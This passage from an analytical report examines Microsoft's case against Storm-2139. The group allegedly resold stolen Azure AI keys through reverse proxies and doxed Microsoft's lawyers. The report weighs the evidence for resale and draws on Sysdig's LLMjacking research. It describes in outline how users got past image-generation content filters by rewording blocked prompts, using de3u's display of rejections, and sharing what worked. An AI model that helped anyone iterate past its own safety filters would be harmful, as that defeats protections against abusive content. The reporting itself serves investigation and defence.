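- It added a rule about finding and managing keys to its process for developing software.
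- It wrote guidance for people who investigate the misuse of AI.
- It reported abusive images and prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The last item is surprising because the amended complaint does not mention images of children. The slides list children among the groups targeted with abusive images, but give no details.

In the May feature, Microsoft adds that it helped the affected customers improve their security and dealt with the ways users had found to get past its filters. Replacing a key stops anyone who has the old one, but the customer could still publish the new one by mistake. The rule about finding keys may help with that, although it isn't clear from the slides whether it covers customers' code or only Microsoft's own.

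## The resale of access and the online community

From the start, Microsoft has described Storm-2139 as a business. According to Masada, buyers got access along with detailed instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft mentioned "varying tiers of service and payment" in its February post and wrote in its 2026 list of operations that its action "severed the group's revenue streams".

Microsoft has not published a price, a sales total or a number of paying customers in its own statements about the group. The only figures come from anonymous emails to its lawyers, and the senders may have been protecting themselves.

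### What Microsoft has said about sales

The amended complaint that Microsoft filed seven weeks after the case became public doesn't explain how the group made money, although the seized website may have shown Microsoft this. Only paragraph 135 deals directly with sales. In it, Microsoft alleges that suppliers sold the enterprise's "technological capabilities", which could mean software, keys or the use of a proxy. The paragraph doesn't specify which of the suppliers were sellers, and it gives no date, price or buyer.

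Other parts of the complaint would also fit a group that charged little or nothing. De3u was open to anyone, and the alleged aim of avoiding the cost of AI services would be a reason to steal keys even if the group had no customers. Microsoft says that five suppliers put money into the enterprise, but it doesn't say that any particular one of them received money from it. It never says that Does 4 to 10 paid. Microsoft asks for the defendants' profits, but a plaintiff can do that without knowing whether there were any.

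None of this rules out sales. De3u was of little use without a working key, so a seller could have given the program away and charged for access to a proxy.

Microsoft's 2026 list gives no revenue estimate in its entry for Storm-2139, though it says that Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, made "millions in illicit revenue". The slides hosted by NCSL, the association of state legislatures, mention a "market for illicit access" but don't give its size. Microsoft may be holding figures back for a criminal case, or it may not have any.

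### The emails to Microsoft's lawyers

After the case became public, Microsoft's lawyers received various emails about it. Microsoft published screenshots of two in its February post, and CyberScoop quoted parts of them.

The longer email is about a community, or "server", on the chat service Discord. The writer said that Azure access was for sale there for over $100. According to CyberScoop, "Drago" allegedly ran the server. The writer also described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and named "Drago", "Asakuri" and a third person whose alias does not appear in the amended complaint. The writer suggested that these people might be stealing millions from Azure, and told the lawyers that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything".

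The shorter email is dated 11 January 2025, the day after the case became public. Its sender told the lawyers to look for "drago", who was "using and selling Azure".

Neither email is strong evidence. Both were anonymous, and Microsoft says that several of the emails its lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame others. A defendant would have had a reason to do that, and a rival seller would have had a reason to get a competitor shut down. The claims about "Drago" match in the two emails, but one person could have sent both, or two people could have repeated the same gossip.

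The 3,500 users could be paying customers, people who used a free service, or accounts that someone opened and never used again. It isn't clear that the proxy and the $100 offer belonged to the same service, so multiplying 3,500 by $100 would not give a useful estimate of revenue.

The longer email included details that an investigator could check, such as a Discord account and links to the proxy software. These were probably more useful to Microsoft than the accusations. The amended complaint, filed in late February, accuses both "Drago" and "Asakuri", but it doesn't independently confirm the emails, because the emails may have led Microsoft to both of them.

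According to Microsoft's description of the screenshot, the writer also accused the proxies of stealing keys and lying about their "donation". This may mean the operators told users that other people had donated the keys. If so, some users might not have known the keys were stolen, whereas Microsoft alleges that Does 4 to 10 all knew they were using the service unlawfully. But the description is brief, and the writer may have meant donations of money.

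### A free group and a commercial group

If the longer email is right, Microsoft was dealing with two groups. The "old guys" were presumably the suppliers in the original complaint, namely "Fiz", Doe 2 in Illinois and Doe 3 in Austria. Jessica Lyons of The Register reported in February 2025 that, according to Microsoft's court filings, the Illinois suspect used the name "Khanon" and created the reverse proxy software. By the email's account, the first group wrote the programs and shared them, perhaps along with access, for free, while the second group, including "Drago" and "Asakuri", ran the same or related software with stolen keys and charged for it.

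The sellers would not have needed help from the people who wrote the proxy, because its code was public. The two groups might have known each other only by reputation, or have disliked each other, as the tone of the email suggests.

The first group wouldn't be innocent even if it never charged anyone. Microsoft alleges that "Fiz" had stolen keys, and a customer whose key is stolen gets the same bill whether the thief sells access or gives it away. But if the group gave access away, Microsoft's description of a single business would be wrong, and the website it seized might have had little to do with the group's income.

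The main reason to doubt the two-group account is that Microsoft was already alleging resale in January, before it received these emails, when its case was against the "old guys". In the 2026 list, it also says the seized domains were used to sell access, and aitism.net, the domain it probably seized, is the one it associates with Doe 3. However, Microsoft hasn't published the evidence for either claim of resale. Both accounts could also be partly true, for example if the first group gave access to friends and charged strangers.

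### Independent research on resale

The similar thefts that Sysdig described in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, May 2024) are useful for testing Microsoft's account of sales. "LLMjacking" is Sysdig's name for using stolen credentials to run large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that writes text, at the owner's expense. The attackers broke into a system through a known flaw in its web software, took cloud credentials and tested whether they worked for AI services. Their script could check credentials for ten services, including Azure.

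The script also referred to the oai reverse proxy, and some of the attackers' requests appeared to come from that program. Brucato concluded that the attackers intended to sell access. He inferred this from the software and did not observe a sale, and he wrote that they might instead have wanted to extract the models' training data. Hiding the keys from users also helps someone who shares access for free.

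Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) gives direct evidence of a sale. It came out on 7 February, four weeks after Microsoft's case became public, and reports an online shop selling 30 days of access to one proxy for $30. The proxy's own statistics showed 132,651 prompts in about four and a half days, with 18 people apparently using it when Sysdig looked. The models listed mainly write text and are not image generators like DALL-E.

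The proxy's software valued this use at about $21,900, counting all the text at the lower price that AI companies charge for input. Sysdig raised the estimate to almost $50,000 by averaging the prices of input and output, which assumes that half the text was output. Sysdig's estimate is probably too high and the lower figure closer, because the average request used about 16,700 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text, and a typical reply is much shorter than half of that.

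Even at the lower figure, a seller who paid the normal price for this much use would need about 4,800 subscribers at $30 a month to break even. A seller with stolen keys can make money from far fewer, because the keys' owners pay for the use. So Microsoft's claim that people sold access to stolen AI services is believable. Sysdig mentions Microsoft's lawsuit but doesn't connect this seller to any of the defendants.

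We can't infer much from the $30 price about the "over $100" in the email either. Microsoft describes the email as being about the sale of Azure keys. A key is a different product from a month's use of a proxy, because the buyer can use it without relying on the seller's server.

Sysdig found more than 20 proxies, some public and some private. Operators could require a password, which also helped them hide how many keys they had. This mix would fit the "varying tiers" in Microsoft's February post, with free public proxies and paid private ones, but it would also fit many small operators with different rules. Sysdig reports that people had made many modified versions of Khanon's original software, so two operators who used it may have had nothing else in common.

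One of Sysdig's findings may be connected to the defendants. The company listed five scripts that attackers used to test stolen credentials, and four have "drago" in their file names. One of the four tests access to the Azure OpenAI Service and checks the status of its content filters. Sysdig published the list 20 days before Microsoft named "Drago" as a defendant, so it didn't get the name from Microsoft's announcement. This gives some support to the claim in the emails that someone called "Drago" was dealing in Azure access. But Sysdig doesn't say who wrote the scripts, other people could have used the same nickname, and scripts for testing keys don't show that anyone sold them.

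More recent work suggests that many buyers of unofficial access have ordinary reasons for wanting it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial "shadow market" for discounted access to leading AI models. It attributes the demand to high prices and to AI companies' regional restrictions, which affect academic researchers in places such as China. These resellers break the companies' terms but do not necessarily use stolen keys. Still, the study and the apparent lack of forbidden images from Does 8 to 10 are both reasons to question Microsoft's description of the group's buyers as "malicious actors".

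### The message board and Discord

Stolen keys appeared on an anonymous message board that was probably 4chan. In the May feature, Microsoft describes the board only as one known for hateful material. Lyons reported that Microsoft monitored 4chan and other platforms the network used, and that this helped it identify suspects.

Sysdig independently found communities on 4chan and Discord that shared access to AI models through proxies. Members used the models for sexual content and for role-play with invented characters. Because 4chan discussions don't stay active for long, people collected links and instructions on Rentry, a website for publishing simple pages. De3u's page was also on Rentry. Some operators scattered the words of a proxy's address around a Rentry page to keep automated tools from collecting it.

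The keys on the message board are some evidence of free sharing. A seller would have little reason to post a working key in public, where anyone could use it and Microsoft might see it. Still, a seller might have posted a few as advertising, and Microsoft doesn't say who posted them or why.

Users shared techniques as well as access. Microsoft's investigators say people revised prompts the filters had blocked and told one another what worked. According to the complaint, de3u made this easier by showing when the service had rejected a prompt for breaking its content policy, so users could keep changing the wording. Some of the "detailed instructions" that Microsoft attributes to sellers may therefore have started as advice from other users.

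It is hard to tell who in these communities belonged to Storm-2139. Microsoft calls the places it watched "the group's monitored communication channels", but anyone can read and post on 4chan, so some of the people discussing the lawsuit there may have been onlookers. Sysdig warns that scams are common where people exchange proxy links, so someone offering access may not have had any to sell.

### How the community reacted to the lawsuit

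The first reaction, an attempt to delete web pages and code, may have come before the public knew about the case. The Hacker News reported the deletion attempts in January, so they happened either while the case was still sealed or very soon after it was unsealed. The defendants could have noticed that they had lost the website before they could read the lawsuit.

Once the case was public, people began guessing who the Does were. According to Lyons, court filings cite a 4chan post of 11 January about the real name of "Fiz". Microsoft's February post includes a screenshot of such a discussion, in which an anonymous user says that "Fiz" had leaked a name on Git and Replit, two tools for programmers. A second post in the screenshot links to a LinkedIn profile.

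Microsoft says that some members posted personal information about its lawyers, which it calls "doxing" (publishing someone's private details, often to encourage harassment). One user claimed to have the lawyers' work photographs, links to their professional profiles, and contact details taken from PDF documents, probably court filings.

The lawyers then received the emails blaming "Drago" and others. Microsoft says these resulted from the doxing, and Lyons suggests that it may therefore have backfired. The doxing may not have made much difference, though. Microsoft's lawyers put their email addresses at the end of the amended complaint, and if they did the same in the original, an informant could have found them there.

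These disclosures helped Microsoft connect people to the aliases, websites and code it had started with. A post about where "Fiz" had leaked a name gave investigators a place to look. Git, for example, records a name with each change to a program, so they could compare the rumor with any copies of the code they had. Early discovery could also have helped Microsoft check a tip against a company's records. Maurice Mason, an investigator at the DCU, said members "started giving up information on each other" under pressure. According to the May feature, the amended complaint then led to more discussion and more evidence.

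Microsoft has published little evidence about "Fiz". The LinkedIn profile in its February post has no posts or followers, and it lists a programming degree that normally takes two years as running from 2006 to 2026. Someone could have made the profile as a joke, or it could belong to an unrelated person with the same name. In the amended complaint, Microsoft says it identified "Fiz" through investigation and discovery, so it may well have better evidence, such as account records, that it hasn't made public.
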